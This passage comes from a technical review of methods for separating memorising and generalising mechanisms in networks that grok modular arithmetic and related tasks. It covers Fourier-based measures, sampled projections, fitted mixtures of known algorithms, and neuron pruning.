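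Restricting the logits to the subspace halves the loss for addition but makes it about five million times higher for subtraction. Restoring the other frequencies barely reduces this increase, but restoring the residual removes nearly all of it.

The residual doesn't behave like a lookup table, although Varma and colleagues would attribute it to memorisation. The first row is the training loss, so the other rows presumably use the training pairs too. A lookup table should do well on those pairs, but the residual alone has a loss of 21.8, far above the 4.57 from assigning equal probabilities to all 97 labels. It apparently works only as a correction to the key waves.

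A network that always splits its probability equally between the right label and one wrong label has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The size of the restricted loss therefore suggests that the key waves may identify the answer only up to its sign, and that the residual distinguishes a−b from b−a. Consistent with this, Furuta and colleagues found that the weights from neurons to logits were biased towards cosines for subtraction, and a cosine has the same value at c and −c. However, a single average loss can't confirm this explanation.

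They also proposed two measures that use a weight matrix instead of the logits. For each of the K frequencies, let μ_k be the size of the matrix's cosine component and ν_k the size of its sine component. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the fraction of these 2K components that exceed half the largest component of the same type. If five of the 48 frequencies for p = 97 are equally strong and the rest are absent, FFD is 5/48, or about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures the balance between cosines and sines:

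FCR = (1/K) Σ_k min(μ_k/ν_k, ν_k/μ_k).

It is 1 if they are equally strong at every frequency and 0 if each frequency has only one of them.

In the embedding, FFD fell for addition and subtraction as the networks generalised, while FCR stayed high. For multiplication, FFD stayed at 1 and FCR fell. Both measures fell for ab+b, which combines multiplication and addition. FFD didn't change for a²+ab+b², which the network failed to learn from 30% of the pairs.

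An FFD of 1 for multiplication could mean that the analysis uses the wrong waves, rather than that the network uses many. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. A network could therefore use a few waves in the exponent. A pair of such waves is spread equally over all the ordinary frequencies, and it contains only cosines or only sines, depending on whether its number of cycles is even or odd.

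Conclusions about timing from either measure need some caution. With a threshold below one half, FFD began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and with a higher one it settled too early. Furuta and colleagues chose one half after seeing these results. Neither measure estimates how much of the output an algorithm produces, and Furuta and colleagues derived no exact algorithm for most of the operations they studied.

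### Parity matching

Restricted loss can also give little early warning when the formula is simple. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted it to parity matching, in which a network predicts whether two whole numbers have the same parity. The answers form a checkerboard when arranged in a table. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, compared with thousands of epochs in the original transformer.

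In one run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600, but something was changing much earlier. Lin and Wang branched off copies at many points in between, briefly changed the weight decay, restored it, and recorded when each copy generalised. Changes before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. From then on, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases reliably made the copies generalise earlier, and larger decreases made them generalise later. This method needs no formula, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, and mapping this one run took 3,310 branches.

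### Images instead of logits

An image generator has no logit for each label, so there is no vector Z to project. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, which studies a diffusion model, a type of model that turns random noise into a picture. The task was addition modulo 23, with the numbers represented by handwritten letters from A to W. The model received pictures of a and b plus a square of noise, and had to turn the noise into the letter for a+b. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, so the model couldn't answer a held-out pair by memorising the swapped one. A separate classifier identified the letter in each finished picture.

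In the simplest version, each letter had one fixed picture and the model produced its answer in one step. Kim and colleagues examined the hidden layer just before its nonlinear function. In a classifier, the hidden directions that correspond to waves in the label can be read from the output weights. Here, they instead estimated these directions by running the model with the correct picture in place of the noise. They then projected the activity from ordinary runs onto each direction, which gave one number per input pair, and compared the resulting table with the formulas for cos(ω_k(a+b)) and sin(ω_k(a+b)).

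At the frequencies k = 1, 3, 7 and 9, the expected products explained between 87% and 96% of the variance. For the cosine direction at k = 1, the fitted function was

138,910 cos(ω_1 a) cos(ω_1 b) − 139,849 sin(ω_1 a) sin(ω_1 b).

The two coefficients are almost equal in size, so this is nearly a pure wave in a+b, with a wave in a−b only 0.3% as strong. At the other seven frequencies, the products explained at most 1%. This result is a useful control because the directions come from runs that included the right answer, and a flawed procedure might have found the sum at every frequency.

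The products were already present before the nonlinear function, so the attention layer must have multiplied the inputs, as in the Clock algorithm. But the percentages describe selected directions in a hidden layer, not how much of the finished picture depends on the arithmetic, so they aren't comparable with the share of a classifier's logits. Projecting the output itself would not have helped, because the key frequencies no longer stood out in the final layer.

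Kim and colleagues then used 256 pictures per letter and let the model generate its answer in 50 steps. The hidden activity was concentrated on five frequencies at first and gradually spread out. When they inserted a noisy picture of a wrong letter early on, the model could still correct it, but from step 20 onwards it never did. Across moduli and alphabets, the step at which the spread accelerated most sharply was a good predictor of when the model stopped making corrections (R² = 0.84).

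Measuring that spread requires all the classes. As an alternative, they used the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and is low when a few directions dominate. The stable rank changed similarly to the spread, and one can compute it for a single class without choosing any waves, but it doesn't show which algorithm those directions carry out.

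### Estimating the projection from a sample

With 256 pictures per letter, the 529 pairs of numbers become about 35 million pairs of pictures. A complete table is then impractical, but the projection doesn't require one, because each of its coefficients is an average. For one input pair, define the score

s_k(a, b) = (2/p) Σ_c Z(a, b, c) cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

Averaging this score over all pairs gives the coefficient of Z_ωk in the full projection, so the average over n randomly chosen pairs is an unbiased estimate of that coefficient. Its standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so a huge table needs no larger sample than a small one with equally variable scores.

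For an ideal Pizza network with one frequency, the score is |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which has a mean of 0.637 and a standard deviation of 0.308. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.010, or 1.5% of the coefficient. The estimated share of variance is slightly too high because squaring the coefficients makes random errors in either direction add to it. This effect is small if the sample includes every label for each chosen pair. For logits that are pure noise, fitting all K waves to n pairs explains about 1/(2n) of the variance, or 0.5% for 100 pairs.

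The choice of inputs matters much more than the sampling error. A pure lookup table has a share of α(1−1/p) in the trigonometric subspace, and in a sample, α becomes the fraction of sampled pairs that the table lists. If a researcher samples only training examples, α is 1 and the table appears 99% trigonometric for p = 113. If the training set is a tiny part of all possible inputs, a uniform sample contains almost none of it, so the table's overlap with the trigonometric subspace disappears along with any sign of memorisation. It is safer to sample training examples and unseen inputs separately and report both results.

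Sampling also doesn't remove the need for a formula, because one has to multiply each sampled logit by the value the algorithm would give the same label on the same input. For the pictures, finding that value only requires knowing which numbers the letters represent, but nobody can write down the logits a particular algorithm would produce for most questions put to a language model.

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used sampling to study the language model Llama-3-8B, without projecting its logits. Each prompt contained five examples of adding the same number k, followed by a new number to which the model had to add k. With inputs from 1 to 100, there are about a trillion such prompts for each k. The researchers averaged the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the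 text, over 100 random prompts per k. Each set of 100 used every number from 1 to 100 exactly once as the final number, so an uneven choice couldn't distort the average.

Most of the model's ability to do the task came from three of its 1,024 heads. In each of them, the information about k lay in six of 128 dimensions. Four varied with the last digit as sines and cosines, and two varied with the number's overall size. Hu and colleagues found these directions by applying principal component analysis to the heads' activity. To show that the heads matter, they used interventions, which provide causal evidence that a share of variance can't. When they added the average outputs of 33 selected heads to prompts without examples, the model answered 85% correctly, compared with 87% when it had real examples.

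### Fitting a mixture of known algorithms

The original split has a formula only for the generalising circuit and assigns everything else to memorisation. In some tasks, researchers can write down the predictions of both. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences drawn from 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain has ten states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next. A model can either identify which training chain a sequence resembles or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone.

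Park and colleagues defined four algorithms. Two of them retrieve memorised training chains, and the other two infer probabilities from the input without using the training chains. One algorithm of each type counts how often single states occur, while the other counts transitions from one state to the next. The fit then looks for four weights w_i that make

Σ_i w_i P_i

as close as possible to the model's predicted probabilities, where P_i are the predictions of algorithm i. It minimises the average squared error over 300 sampled chains. The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, which prevents the algorithms from cancelling one another. An ordinary projection has neither restriction.

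The fit was close, with a typical error of about 0.001 that rose to around 0.005 where the model was switching between algorithms. Park and colleagues also added four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicts state 0. These received almost no weight, and the weights of the real algorithms followed the same pattern as before.

A harder test used chains the model had never seen. With 64 training chains, the fitted weights shifted from inference to retrieval after about 1,000 training steps. Park and colleagues fitted these weights only on training chains, but the weights still correctly predicted that error on new chains would first fall and then rise. The predicted error was always slightly too high, so the model probably relies less on retrieval when a sequence is unfamiliar. The mixture is therefore a good approximation, but its weights vary slightly between inputs.

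Having a formula for memorisation doesn't eliminate the problem of overlap. With two algorithms and a model's predictions M, the least-squares weight of the first is

w = (M − P_2)·(P_1 − P_2) / |P_1 − P_2|².

If the two algorithms make nearly the same predictions, the denominator is close to zero, so a small deviation in M can change the weight a lot. The sample must therefore include inputs on which the algorithms disagree.

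The weights also differ in meaning from the strengths in Varma and colleagues' theory, which adds logits, not probabilities. Suppose one algorithm gives the first of two labels a probability of 99% and another gives it 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, but averaging the logits gives 91%. A network that combines circuits in one of these ways may fit poorly under the other.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reduced the comparison to two predictors and applied it to three tasks, including linear regression. The memorising predictor M assumes that the current task is one from training. The generalising predictor G assumes that it comes from the whole distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. For a network h and a distance d, they computed

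r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)

and rescaled it to (r+1)/2, which is 0 for a network identical to G and 1 for one identical to M. A network equally far from both gets 0.5, even if it resembles neither, so the absolute distances are needed too, and they report them.

Wurgaft and colleagues then tried to predict the mixture instead of fitting it separately at each point in training. Their theory weights each predictor by how well it explains the data and how complex it is. With only three free parameters, the theory closely matched the transformers' predictions, including under training conditions they hadn't used for the fit. This supports the two-predictor account more strongly than fitting every network separately would, because separate fits have more free parameters, which can hide errors in the account.

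### Separating mechanisms inside the network

Other methods divide up the network itself. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for separate groups of neurons. Their networks received 40 values, each +1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them. The networks had to learn which three from 1,000 training examples, out of about a trillion possible inputs. To find the neurons that determined the predictions, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights first and kept the smallest group that left every prediction on the chosen data unchanged.

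This group shrank by orders of magnitude as the network generalised. In five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of the 1,000 hidden neurons. Merrill and colleagues built networks by hand that compute the same product with 4, 6 or 8 neurons, and suggested that the trained networks use something like the two larger designs. The matching sizes are weak evidence for that, but pruning does reveal a difference in implementation that the outputs would not show. Pruning also makes it possible to run the small group and the remaining neurons separately. After grokking, the small group reproduced the full network's predictions, while the remaining neurons matched them less well.

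The method needs no formula or complete table, but it assumes that neurons with small incoming weights are unimportant, even though their outgoing weights may be large. It identifies the final group in hindsight, since these neurons' average weights did not differ from the others' until shortly before grokking. It also does not show that the remaining neurons only memorise. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer already answered the swapped versions of its training pairs before it grokked.

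The corrupted labels in *To grok or not to grok* make the two groups easier to tell apart. In its main example, the network had 500 hidden neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. *To grok or not to grok* ranks neurons by their inverse participation ratio. For a list of Fourier coefficients x_i, this is

Σ_i |x_i|⁴ / (Σ_i |x_i|²)².

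It is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/p if all p coefficients are equally large. Each neuron's score is the average over its two lists of input weights and its list of output weights.

Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first gradually erased the wrong labels but not the general rule. When the highest-scoring neurons were removed first, the network lost the general rule but still reproduced the wrong labels it had memorised. Together, these results are better evidence for two mechanisms than either is alone. An output projection couldn't have shown that the high-scoring neurons generalise, because it makes even a lookup table perfectly accurate.

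In this two-layer network, the logits from the two groups of neurons add up exactly to the original logits, so one could project each group's logits separately and measure how much of the memorising group's output lies in the trigonometric subspace. Dividing the neurons still depends on knowing that periodic weights belong to the general rule, and on each neuron belonging mostly to one group. Liu and Lu's results suggest that the second condition holds only approximately.

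It may fail altogether in networks that learn several tasks. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that every major weight matrix in its networks contributed to all the tasks, and that no factorisation of the final weights isolated any one task's structure. The weight updates during training did stay within a low-dimensional subspace, so the training history contained structure that was not apparent from the final weights alone.
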